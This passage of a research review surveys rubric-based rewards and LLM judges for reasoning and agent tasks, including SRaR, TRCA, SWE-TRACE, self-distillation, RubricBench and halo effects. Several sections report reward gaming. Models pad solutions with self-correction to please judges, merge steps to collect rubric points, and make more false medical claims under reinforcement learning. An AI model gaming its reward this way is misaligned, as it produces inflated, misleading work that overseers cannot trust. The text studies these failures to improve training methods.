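For the smaller model, SRaR scored 3.6 points higher than the method that uses a single rubric score. Tying rubric items to steps helped most for pitfalls. With only PITFALL items in the rubric, SRaR scored 4.3 points higher than the single-score method, compared with 2.9 points higher with only SUGGEST items. This makes sense because a mistake happens at a particular place, and spreading the penalty over the whole solution also penalizes the sound steps.

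The larger model's gain of 2.75 points comes almost entirely from two benchmarks, OlympiadBench (+7.4) and Minerva Math (+6.6), where it had one attempt per problem. On the three competition sets with 32 attempts per problem, it gained less than a point. Xie and colleagues argue that longer solutions benefit more, because the smaller model's gains correlated strongly with the number of steps (0.91 across the six benchmarks). The larger model's results are evidence against this, since it gained 6.6 points on Minerva Math, which had the shortest solutions (1.6 steps on average), but only 0.8 points on AIME 2025, which had the longest (3.6 steps).

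Two ablations on the smaller model suggest that most of the gain comes from assigning scores to steps at all. Outcome training scored 67.85 without numbered headings and 67.26 with them, so the format alone has little effect. A version of SRaR that merged the outcome and rubric into one reward before assigning it to steps scored 72.06. Replacing the judge changed the score more than merging the rewards did. With two other judges, one with only 4 billion parameters, SRaR scored about 71, which still beat a single rubric score.

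SRaR beat the single-score method on all four code benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. It beat outcome training by 1.9 points on LiveCodeBench, scored about the same on two other benchmarks, and scored 0.7 points lower on the fourth. Unit tests may already supply most of what a rubric could add.

### Looping and faithful reasoning

A judge may mistake visible checking for good reasoning. Xie and colleagues argue that a single rubric score therefore teaches a model to keep correcting itself. They looked for this behavior in 960 solutions to AIME 2025 (32 for each of the 30 problems). They counted a solution as looping if it contained more than 20 self-correction phrases, started step 1 more than once, repeated a step heading, or consisted of more than 10% duplicate paragraphs.

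| Model | Looping | Self-correction phrases per solution | Accuracy when looping | Accuracy when not looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.8% | 0.9 | 25.9% | 16.1% |
| One rubric score per solution | 48.1% | 25.4 | 24.2% | 53.4% |
| SRaR | 26.5% | 14.8 | 42.5% | 52.8% |

The untrained model looped most often, so training on rubrics did not introduce looping, but the kind of loop changed. The untrained model rarely corrected itself, so its loops must mostly have been repeated headings or paragraphs. Both rubric methods greatly increased self-correction, though SRaR increased it less. Because the table includes no model trained only on outcomes, it doesn't show how much of this increase the rubrics caused.

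Accuracy was almost the same for both rubric methods when the solution didn't loop, so on this benchmark SRaR seems to have helped mainly by letting more solutions reach an answer. For example, one problem asks for the number of ways to choose 8 of 16 chairs so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The model trained on single scores wrote 63 self-correction phrases and ran out of space, while the SRaR model correctly answered 2,907. The accuracy comparison is only rough, however, because the two columns cover different mixtures of problems.

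Xie and colleagues also report that the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% (10 of 29) with the single-score method to 46.7% (14 of 30) with SRaR. These figures come from a single attempt at each AIME 2025 problem, and the 12-point difference is about the size of its standard error.

The paper stresses that none of SRaR's 14 right answers contained a wrong step, compared with 2 of 12 for the single-score method. If SRaR's true rate were also 1 in 6, it would still produce 14 right answers with no wrong steps about 8% of the time. None of the untrained model's four right answers contained a wrong step either.

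### Comparing steps by number

SRaR compares steps at the same position in different solutions, whatever they contain. If one solution to the sweets problem uses step 1 to restate the question, each of its later steps is compared with different work in the other solutions. Its second step might set up the fraction correctly and earn 0.2 points, while the second steps of the others satisfy two criteria and earn 0.4, so training would discourage a correct step because of its position.

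A solution can also gain by merging its steps. Suppose three solutions satisfy one criterion in each of four steps, earning 0.2 points per step, and a fourth has all its work under step 1 and earns 0.8 there. After normalisation, the fourth solution gets +1.73 for all its text, while the others get −0.58 for their first steps and nothing for the rest. Merging steps therefore inflates the reward under Xie and colleagues' formula in this example, although they write that it would only make the credit coarser.

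In an ablation without the normalisation across rollouts, a criterion that every solution satisfied still added to the advantage, and the policy learned to merge its steps into one long step that collected all the points. Average accuracy fell to 56.76, not far above the untrained model. The full method avoided this collapse, but its steps can still be very uneven. The solution to the chairs problem has three steps: understanding the problem, counting the arrangements and reporting the answer. Nearly all the reasoning is in the second step, so nearly all of it gets the same rubric score.

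### Whether the rubric can still be gamed

Xie and colleagues normalise the outcome and rubric scores separately, which stops the rubric from changing the mean and standard deviation used for the outcome. But the method then adds the two parts together, so a solution that gets an undeserved point from the judge still ends up with a higher advantage. Their claim that separate normalisation means "no rollout can inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric" therefore doesn't follow.

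Xie and colleagues prove in an appendix that the rubric part and the outcome part have the same average squared size. When four of eight solutions have the right answer, the outcome part is +1 for those four and −1 for the others. If seven solutions earn the same points for a step and the eighth earns more, the rubric part gives the eighth +2.65 for that step, which outweighs the −1 for a wrong answer. The method can therefore reward a good step in a failed solution, but a mistaken verdict has just as much influence as a correct one.

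Scoring steps separately may still discourage padding for another reason. If a model adds a needless check in step 5, the check can't raise the score of step 2, whereas with a single score it could raise the advantage of the entire solution. But a needless check inside a step that earns points would still be rewarded.

### Scoring changes in an agent's environment

Similar steps are easier to compare in agent tasks, because a program can inspect the state of the environment after each action. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) score the change each action produces. They designed the method for the start of training, when success is rare. In their sample, 96.5% of attempts by a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed, and 85.6% of groups contained no success, so an outcome reward could not distinguish between attempts in those groups.

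Human annotators and a language model found useful signals in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts. This count is generous because it includes actions whose only merit was running without an error, and TRCA gives no points for that alone.

Before training, GPT-5.6-sol wrote 15 yes-or-no tests for each type of environment. Five check for **evidence**, such as the location of an object the task needs, five for **execution**, such as picking that object up, and five for **invalidity**, such as a command the environment rejects. A program fills in the tests with each task's details. For putting a hot cup in a cabinet, the tests would refer to a cup, heating and a cabinet. Ordinary code then applies the tests throughout training, without a judge.

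The reward for an action has two parts. The first, r^F, adds up the points for every test the action passes and subtracts points for invalid actions. The second, r^B, counts only evidence and execution tests that the agent has not passed before in the same attempt. The full reward is

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,r^F + \lambda\,r^B, \qquad \lambda = 0.8$$

If each test is worth 0.2 points, picking up the cup for the first time earns 0.2 from each part, so r is 0.2. Dropping the cup and picking it up again earns points only from the first part, so r is 0.04. Setting λ to 1 removes this small reward for repetition, but success in ALFWorld, the simulated household, fell from 92.0% to 88.3% with that setting.

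Each action's score is the sum of the rewards from that point on, including the final outcome, with later rewards counting for less. TRCA compares this score with those of other actions taken in a similar situation, such as on the same type of shop page with the same options selected. It can therefore compare agents that reach such a page after different numbers of actions, which SRaR cannot do.

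With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, TRCA succeeded in 78.4% of tasks in WebShop, the simulated shop, compared with 71.4% for outcome training and 75.5% for GraphGPO, the best earlier method tested. In ALFWorld, TRCA succeeded in 92.0% of tasks, compared with 77.9% for outcome training. GraphGPO's 91.7% was practically equal to TRCA's result, which varied by about 2.7 points between runs.

These results show that fixed rules can work for individual actions. The cruder rule that Fan and colleagues tried in ALFWorld rewarded any new action that had an effect, whereas TRCA rewards only effects that the task needs. But TRCA's tests check the action and the environment's response, not the reasoning that the agent wrote beforehand. A mathematical argument changes nothing outside the text, so a program would have no comparable state to inspect.

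### Scoring only the finished attempt

Software agents also act in an environment that a program can inspect, but Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) chose not to reward individual actions in *SWE-TRACE*. The abstract mentions feedback on intermediate steps, but the training reward depends only on the finished attempt. They made this choice because they had no human labels for individual steps, and the scorer had learned from pairs of complete attempts in which a judge preferred one to the other.

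For each software issue, a model writes a rubric about the process. It covers which files and functions the agent should examine, what kind of edit it should make, whether it repeats tests needlessly and how many steps it should take. The scorer reads the whole attempt and returns a score s between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests fail} \\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass} \end{cases}$$

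where γ is between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.6, a failed attempt earns at most 0.4 and a successful one at least 0.6. As in RLCER, a failure can never score higher than a success. SRaR gives no such guarantee for the steps of a solution. The cost is that every action in an attempt still receives the same advantage, including the useless ones.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, a 4-billion-parameter model resolved 38.9% of the issues with the rubric reward, up from 36.2% with a reward based only on test results. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 61.1% to 63.5%. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue with the rubric reward. Han and colleagues did not compare it with a version that rewards individual actions, so the results don't show which is better.

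After training, the same scorer was also used on single actions. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, the scorer rates the attempt so far with each one added, and the agent carries out the most promising. This raised the larger model's result from 63.5% to 71.2%. Running several complete attempts and choosing among them gave 69.9% and took 64 minutes per issue instead of 37. Choosing individual actions added only 1.8 points for the smaller model. Evidently, a scorer trained on complete attempts can rank individual actions well enough to be useful, at least with a strong policy.

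### Guidance for every token

Two methods from 2026 avoid both judges and scores by giving the rubric to a copy of the model. The **student** sees only the question and writes an attempt. The **teacher**, a frozen copy of the same model, sees the question and the rubric. It does not write an answer. It reads the student's attempt and, at each point, calculates how probable it would find every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, a process called **self-distillation**. In the version by Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, training reduces

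$$\sum_t \text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, \text{rubric}, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here x is the question, y_{<t} is the student's text so far, and KL is the distance between the student's and teacher's probabilities. Suppose that after step 1 of the sweets problem, the student assigns the word "Cancel" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher, whose input includes a criterion against invalid simplifications, assigns it 0.1. Training lowers the student's probability for "Cancel" at that point and changes little where the student and teacher agree.

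Gu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way, using rubrics from a generator they had already trained. The model's average score on six sets of mostly scientific questions rose from 65.9 to 70.6. Reinforcement learning with a judge given a rubric reached 69.6, and training with a teacher given a reference answer instead of a rubric reached 69.7. These scores measure final answers and whole responses, not individual reasoning steps.

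The content of the criteria may have contributed little. When the teacher received a rubric written for a different question, the average was still 70.0, so the right rubric accounts for only 0.6 of the 4.7-point gain. A generic rubric used for all questions gave 69.9. Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher uses the reference answer to correct for a bad rubric, but in their formula this teacher doesn't see the answer. Perhaps any list of requirements makes the teacher answer more carefully, and the student learns to do the same.

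Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, applied almost the same idea to whole answers in medicine and science. Showing a model the rubric raised its score by 31 to 46 points. After training, a student that never saw the rubric gained about a fifth as much in medicine and a ninth as much in science. Across four models, the student's average gain was 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, about the same as the 5.9 and 4.5 points from reinforcement learning with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Self-distillation avoided between 1.0 and 1.6 million calls to the judge per training run. With a stronger judge, reinforcement learning did clearly better than self-distillation in science (39.2% against 35.9% for one model) and about equally well in medicine.

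Removing the judge also seems to reduce the incentive to make claims beyond the model's knowledge. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check the medical claims of a 7-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised the number of claims per answer from about 16 to 38 and the share of false claims from 31% to 45%. With self-distillation, the model made about 26 claims per answer, and 35% were false.

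However, the method ran into a problem with models that reason before they answer. In a separate test, 70–73% of the teacher's reasoning traces mentioned the rubric despite instructions not to, and some ticked off the criteria by number. A student trained to imitate these traces would learn to cite criteria it can't see. Rezaei and colleagues therefore left the reasoning trace out of the training loss, which improved scores by 2 to 4 points. As a result, their reasoning models received guidance on every token of the final answer but not on the reasoning that led to it.

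## How generated criteria compare with human-written ones

Having models write criteria saves labour, and researchers hope it will also reveal properties of good reasoning that people have missed. Large studies of reasoning traces have found several properties that predict correct answers, but people proposed most of them. Generated criteria can also be wrong, and a judge that follows a bad one may do worse than a judge with no criteria.

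### Failed steps and right answers

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) looked for properties that separate correct from incorrect reasoning traces. Ten reasoning models attempted 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, 16 times each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned every trace into a graph and marked the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The **failed-step fraction** is the fraction of a trace's steps marked this way.

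Hard problems lead to more abandoned attempts and more wrong answers, so a simple correlation between the two would be misleading. Feng and colleagues therefore subtracted each problem's average, to compare each trace only with others on the same problem. Traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct for all ten models and both subjects. For most models, correct traces were also shorter and contained proportionally less review (checking, restating or undoing earlier work).

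The result for review is surprising because many human-written lists of good reasoning behaviour include verification and backtracking. Models may review more after their reasoning has already gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that reviewing does harm.

Feng and colleagues then had the models attempt each AIME 2025 problem 64 times. Choosing the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over choosing at random. Claude 3.7 drew the graphs without seeing the answers, and it was the weakest of the models at these problems, so measuring the failed-step fraction does not seem to require solving the problem. The gain shows that the correlation is strong enough to be useful, but it is not the causal evidence Feng and colleagues call it, because choosing among finished traces does not change any of them.

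For a better test of causation, the team edited the traces. They cut off 80 wrong traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b, each after a failed branch, and had the model continue each one eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
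|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt continues to influence the reasoning after the model has abandoned it. The true effect is probably smaller than the effect reported in the table, because all of these traces had ended in wrong answers, so replacing almost any passage with a fresh attempt should help on average. Deleting other passages of the same length would show how much of the gain is specific to failed branches.

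The researchers proposed the failed-step fraction themselves and used a model only to measure it. The fraction misses any error that goes undetected in the trace. The digit-cancelling solution to the sweets problem has no abandoned steps, so its failed-step fraction is 0, the best possible score.

### The shape of a trace

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) automated more of the search in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*. Their method split each trace into thoughts at phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and a language model labelled each thought as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying. The thoughts formed a tree, with a new branch wherever the trace returned to an earlier stage. A graph neural network then learned to predict from this tree whether the final answer was right.

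Across five reasoning models, the method's predictions were correct for 74.7% of traces on average, compared with 69.0% for predictions based on length alone. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%. Unlike Feng and colleagues, this team did not compare traces on the same problem, so some of the accuracy may come from recognising hard problems. The shape of a trace does carry information about the question, since in a separate test the method identified which of two benchmarks a trace came from 84% of the time.

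To find out what the network had learned, Jiang and colleagues used a tool that highlights the most influential parts of each tree. They grouped the highlighted parts of wrong traces into four patterns: too many branches from one step, too many thoughts on one step, a long path with hardly any branches, and jumps that skip stages. This is closer to discovery, because nobody had specified that these patterns were bad. But the network could only combine categories that people had chosen, and people named the patterns. The published frequencies also come from 100 wrong answers, so they don't show how common the patterns are in right ones.

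Jiang and colleagues used the network to choose among ten attempts at hard programming problems, without editing any traces. It beat a process reward model by 6.2 points for one policy and 1.8 points for another. The percentages fit test sets of about 65 and 57 problems, so the leads would be about four problems and one problem, respectively.

Other studies suggest that the effect of checking depends on how researchers measure it. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) fitted a regression to 500 traces. In correct traces, checking more often came right after reading the problem or giving an answer. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compared right and wrong traces by different models on the same logic problem. Wrong traces consistently contained more backtracking, but the effect of checking varied between models. A criterion such as "checks its work" may therefore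 be too coarse if the timing of checks matters more than their amount.

Lee and colleagues had a model propose the properties for the CoT Encyclopedia, but a person could easily have listed the six broad contrasts that remained after grouping.

### Good and bad rubrics for the same judge

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested judges that used rubrics from their own base models, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Tulu3 and Qwen3. The judges picked the better of two whole answers rather than assessing reasoning steps. The pairs came from the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more polished style.

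For each pair, the base model wrote five rubrics, and GPT-5 scored them from 1 to 5. Rubrics that scored 4 or 5 counted as good, and those that scored 1 or 2 counted as bad. The experiment used 300 pairs that had at least one of each.

| Rubric given to the judge | Accuracy, Tulu3 | Accuracy, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

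A random rubric made little difference, and with 300 pairs, changes of 1 or 2 points could easily be due to chance. The large gain from good rubrics is partly circular, because GPT-5 scored each rubric partly on how well it distinguished the chosen answer from the rejected one. A rubric could count as good because it favoured the answer the judge was supposed to pick. The 74.7% figure therefore doesn't predict how much a careful rubric would help when nobody knows which answer is better.

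The experiment shows that the judge follows its rubric, as Kawabata and Sugawara wanted to establish. It also shows that a bad rubric can mislead a judge that would otherwise have been right. The researchers selected pairs that had a bad rubric, so the results don't measure how common bad rubrics are.

### Training a judge to reject rubrics

Kawabata and Sugawara's remedy, also called C2, trains one model to write better rubrics and another to ignore misleading ones. It needs only pairs of answers with a known preference. For each pair, the base model judges once without a rubric and once with each of 16 rubrics that it has written. The margin of a judgement is

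$$m = \log P(\text{picks the better answer}) - \log P(\text{picks the worse answer})$$

If m₀ is the margin without a rubric and m(r) the margin with rubric r, then

$$r \text{ is helpful if } m(r) > \max(0, m_0), \qquad r \text{ is misleading if } m(r) < \min(0, m_0)$$

Suppose the judge picks the better answer with probability 0.6 when it has no rubric, so m₀ is 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 has a margin of 1.39 and is helpful. One that lowers it to 0.45 has a margin of −0.20 and is misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 0.55 is neither, because the judge is still more likely to pick the better answer than the worse one.

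The method keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair. With Tulu3, 4,903 of 5,000 training pairs had at least one of each, so for nearly every pair, whether a rubric helped or misled depended on which one the model happened to write. The rubric writer learns to prefer the helpful rubrics. Training rewards the judge for picking the better answer and for correctly labeling a rubric as helpful or misleading. After training, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without one.

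The test pairs are new and the judge doesn't know the preferred answer, so the results avoid the circularity of the earlier experiment. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was as follows:

| Method | Tulu3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, no rubric | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| Trained judge, rubrics from its base model | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |
| Trained judge, rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4% | 78.4% |

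The gain of about 3 to 4 points over using no rubric is far smaller than the gain from rubrics that GPT-5 had rated good. With C2, the Qwen3 judge matched the results achieved using rubrics from a model four times its size, but the Tulu3 judge remained far behind.

### Human rubrics for the same judges

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better judges do with human rubrics. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers to requests in chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Two annotators wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. Some pairs were chosen because one answer contained flawed reasoning, but the judges compared whole answers.

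| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they generated themselves, about 26 points on average. Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human-written criteria per pair. The generated rubrics seem to lack a few important criteria that longer lists don't supply.

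The gap between generated and human-written rubrics would probably be smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues chose pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which the reasoning was flawed. Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than chance on these pairs. Gunjal and colleagues found no gap when they trained a model on medical questions, as long as the model writing the rubrics could see a reference answer.

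No judge scored above about 85%, even with human rubrics. Some pairs are matters of taste, but judges also failed to apply criteria they had understood. One rubric required a complete replacement for a function. The judge noted that one answer offered only a partial patch, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Marking some criteria as mandatory might prevent such mistakes.

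### Criteria from one model, verdicts from another

Many training methods use one model to write criteria and another to apply them, which works only if both interpret the criteria the same way. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) studied this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote five to eight criteria for each of four datasets of conversations, summaries and responses to instructions, then used those criteria to score whole texts.

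Siro and colleagues write that more than 80% of the distinct generated criteria matched a human-written one on most datasets. When their figures are averaged over the five models, this holds for only two of the four datasets. The generated criteria matched human ones well for conversation but less well for summaries. Only 40% of GPT-4o-mini's criteria for news summaries matched human ones, or 20% when its prompt included examples.

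The models were fairly consistent when they applied their own criteria under different prompts, but agreement between models was limited. GPT-4o's criteria transferred to other models better than those of open models such as Llama. Even with human criteria, the models' scores correlated strongly with human scores (about 0.8 to 0.9) only for conversation and responses to instructions. For biomedical summaries, which require factual knowledge, the correlation was below 0.3. Checking a reasoning step is probably more like judging these summaries than rating a conversation for tone.

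C2's results seem to contradict this, because the Tulu3 judge gained 15 points from a larger model's rubrics. But the larger model could see both answers when it wrote each rubric, and it wrote a passage of reasoning to go with the checklist. Some of the gain may have come from its own judgment of the answers.

### How criteria go wrong

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe faults they met while building a judge for agents that operate websites. They estimate that better rubric design alone accounted for about half of the judge's improvement in agreement with people. Their list, together with the failures in RubricBench, covers most of what can go wrong with a criterion:

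- **Requirements the task never stated.** One RubricBench request was for Java code to convert database queries from one language to another. The generated rubric insisted on a particular library that the user had not mentioned.
- **Several penalties for one error.** If a solution to the sweets problem gives the share of red sweets as 18/64, it may fail separate criteria for the share, the simplified fraction and the final answer. Judging each later step as if the earlier ones were right avoids this.
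- **Vague wording.** "Simplifies the fraction" sounds specific, but the digit-cancelling trace satisfies it. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which an underspecified criterion lets a wrong answer pass, and another in which an error escapes because the rubric has no criterion for it.
- **Criteria fitted to the trace.** When one call to a model both writes and applies the rubric, the model tends to write criteria that suit what the agent did. A model that has just read the digit-cancelling trace might ask whether the trace "removes the common digit".
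- **Reversed direction.** A RubricBench user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric gave credit for asking for the rate. The generated rubric gave credit for a numerical result, so the judge preferred an answer that had made up a rate of 3%.

A reversed criterion is the most harmful of these in training, because it makes the policy worse each time the judge applies it correctly. A vague criterion mostly adds noise, unless the policy learns to exploit it.

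Rosset and colleagues write the rubric from the task alone, before giving the model the agent's trace, so that the criteria aren't fitted to that trace. This conflicts with deriving criteria from traces. One compromise is to derive criteria from some traces and apply them to others, as ARBOR does with its stored criteria.

Rosset and colleagues also use conditional criteria, which drop out of the score when they don't apply. This could help with rubrics that require one route to a solution. Suppose a rubric for the sweets problem gives equal weight to setting up the right share, reducing it to 1/4 and reaching 5. A trace that multiplies 20 by 16 and divides by 64 skips the reduction, so it scores 2/3. If the second criterion required any simplification to follow a valid rule, it would not apply to this trace, which would score 2/2. The digit-cancelling trace would still fail that criterion.

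Models do not reliably find faults in rubrics when asked to check them. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, damaged human-written rubrics in eight ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault. It was right for 56.7% of the rubrics, and it recognised undamaged rubrics as sound only 18% of the time. A classifier using 17 numerical measurements identified the fault in 75.0% of the damaged rubrics, but it compared each one with its undamaged original, which would not exist in practice.

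Human-written rubrics can also be flawed: Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. However, GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential by playing a panel of five experts, so the finding may partly reflect how that model ranks criteria.

### Disagreement and discovery

Agreement with human rubrics cannot measure whether generated criteria reveal anything new. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues count every generated criterion that matches no human one as a "hallucination", and found rates of 54% to 76% for five methods of generating rubrics. Suppose a human rubric for the sweets problem includes the right share, the multiplication by 20 and the answer 5. The generated criterion "every simplification follows from a valid rule" would catch the error that the human rubric misses, but the benchmark would count it as a hallucination.

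Many of the unmatched criteria were probably reasonable. In another analysis, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues rated 732 generated criteria for how necessary they were to the request. The lowest rating went to 17.9% of them, compared with 10.1% of human-written criteria. If these generated criteria are typical, most of the unmatched ones would also have scored above the lowest rating.

Measured overlap between generated and expert rubrics also depends on how a match is defined. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) found that overlap fell from about 0.5 to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they counted only pairs in which one criterion logically implied the other. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that rubrics more similar to human ones did not necessarily lead to better judgements. *GenRubric* (2026) avoids comparing wording by checking whether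 generated and expert rubrics rank the same answers in the same order. But this treats the expert order as correct, so a new criterion that rightly changed the order would count against the generated rubric.

Skalnes and colleagues compared generated rubrics with expert-written ones by editing answers. GPT-5.6-Terra answered 105 medical questions from HealthBench, and three other models wrote rubrics from the questions alone. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited its answers to satisfy every generated criterion while changing as little as possible. With rubrics from Opus-5, the edited answers satisfied a net 11% of the expert criteria they had failed. With rubrics from the two other models, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Edits that made answers fail the generated criteria had a much larger effect, making them also fail 55–70% of the expert criteria they had satisfied.

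Generated and expert rubrics therefore seem to penalize the same faults in bad answers, but reward different improvements to answers that are already good. This may explain why Gunjal and colleagues' small model gained from generated rubrics, since it probably had more basic faults to correct. Editing answers to satisfy the expert criteria also did little to raise their scores on the generated rubrics. A comparison with expert rubrics can't show whether the extra criteria in generated rubrics are valuable or padding.

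RubricBench's accuracy figures are harder to dismiss, because they depend on whether the judge picks the better answer, not on whether the generated criteria match human ones. Any useful new criteria in the generated rubrics did not make up for the missing ones. For reasoning traces, a fair test of discovery would check whether the generated criteria that match no human one help predict correct answers on new problems, after accounting for the human criteria. Statistical filters can do part of this. Editing traces to satisfy a criterion, much as Feng and colleagues deleted failed branches, could show whether that criterion affects the answer.

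## Overlapping criteria and how to weight them

A rubric of sound criteria can still give a trace the wrong score if several of them measure the same thing. If three of four equally weighted criteria depend on whether the logic holds, logic accounts for three quarters of the score, even if nobody intended that.

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that three of its four criteria for judging reasoning traces largely overlapped. Nine models solved problems from six benchmarks, and GPT-4o-mini rated their traces from 1 to 5 on faithfulness (no contradictions or hidden shortcuts), coherence (each step follows from the last), utility (steps that help, with correct calculations) and factuality (claims grounded in the problem). Across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark, faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, where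 1 means identical rankings. Factuality correlated with the other three at 0.35 to 0.61.

Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four qualities (a correlation of 0.994). But the overlapping scores were not quite interchangeable. When Pathak and colleagues tested how well the scores carried over to a benchmark left out of the calculation, dropping faithfulness left the correlation on that benchmark at 0.71, while dropping coherence or utility lowered it to 0.62 or 0.63.

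### One quality or one overall impression

These scores may rise and fall together because reasoning that is good by one criterion tends to be good by the others. A trace that goes wrong often becomes both illogical and unhelpful. Alternatively, the judge's overall impression may influence every score, which researchers in educational testing call a **halo effect**. The setup made this effect possible, since GPT-4o-mini was shown the correct answer and gave all four scores in a single reply.

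The definitions also overlap. The judge is instructed to deduct marks for shortcut reasoning under faithfulness, for missing logic under coherence and for incorrect calculations under utility. A step that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 could lose marks on all three, even if the judge's score on one criterion doesn't influence its scores on the others.

A halo effect alone can't explain the pattern, because it should have affected factuality scores too. Some Phi-4-Reasoning traces scored 5 for factuality but 2 or less for faithfulness and utility. Their claims fitted the problem, but the reasoning had broken down into repetition.

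Asking about each quality in a separate call helps to distinguish between the explanations. If the qualities really go together, their scores should still correlate when the judge cannot see the scores it gave for the others. Sunkavalli (2026) tried this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, using student essays rather than reasoning traces. The essays came from a larger audit of 12 judges. Sunkavalli fixed the audit's main hypotheses before collecting data but added this test later.

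The judges marked 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's overall quality, each judge's severity and each competency's difficulty, then correlated what remained. The leftover correlation averaged 0.26. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call, their median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, so about half of it came from scoring the competencies together. The rest may reflect real links between competencies, or an impression that the judge still forms by reading the whole essay.

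The audit also shows that such measurements depend on which essays are compared and which raters the statistical model includes. The planned comparison suggested that the judges had more halo than trained human raters, but the judges and humans had marked different sets of essays. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same essays and traits, no judge had more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The leftover correlation for the same human raters rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when the judges were added to a model that had covered only humans. Sunkavalli regards the comparison with humans as unresolved.

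Judging criteria together can also change verdicts without making them more alike. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, describes **rubric interference**, in which the verdict on one criterion depends on which others are in the prompt. Qwen3-32B judged whole medical answers, first on one criterion at a time and then on up to ten together. Its verdicts matched 88.7% of the time, but only 36% of answers kept all their verdicts. Repeated runs under the same conditions agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation does not explain the changes.

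Adding irrelevant criteria from unrelated conversations also changed at least one score for 80% of answers to scientific questions. In one example with another model, judging three criteria together raised the comprehension score from 3 to 4 and lowered the factual support score from 3 to 2. A halo effect would have kept these scores close. This interference shows that verdicts from a single call are not independent, but Sunkavalli's test is better evidence that a shared impression makes them correlate.

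Judging criteria separately does not always make the verdicts more accurate. On the medical answers, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of verdicts when it judged criteria together and 72.9% when it judged them separately. For Qwen3-32B, agreement was slightly higher with separate judging (83.0% against 81.5%). Training models to give the same verdicts in both settings made Qwen3-8B much more consistent, but its agreement with GPT-4.1 when judging criteria together fell to 73.1%.

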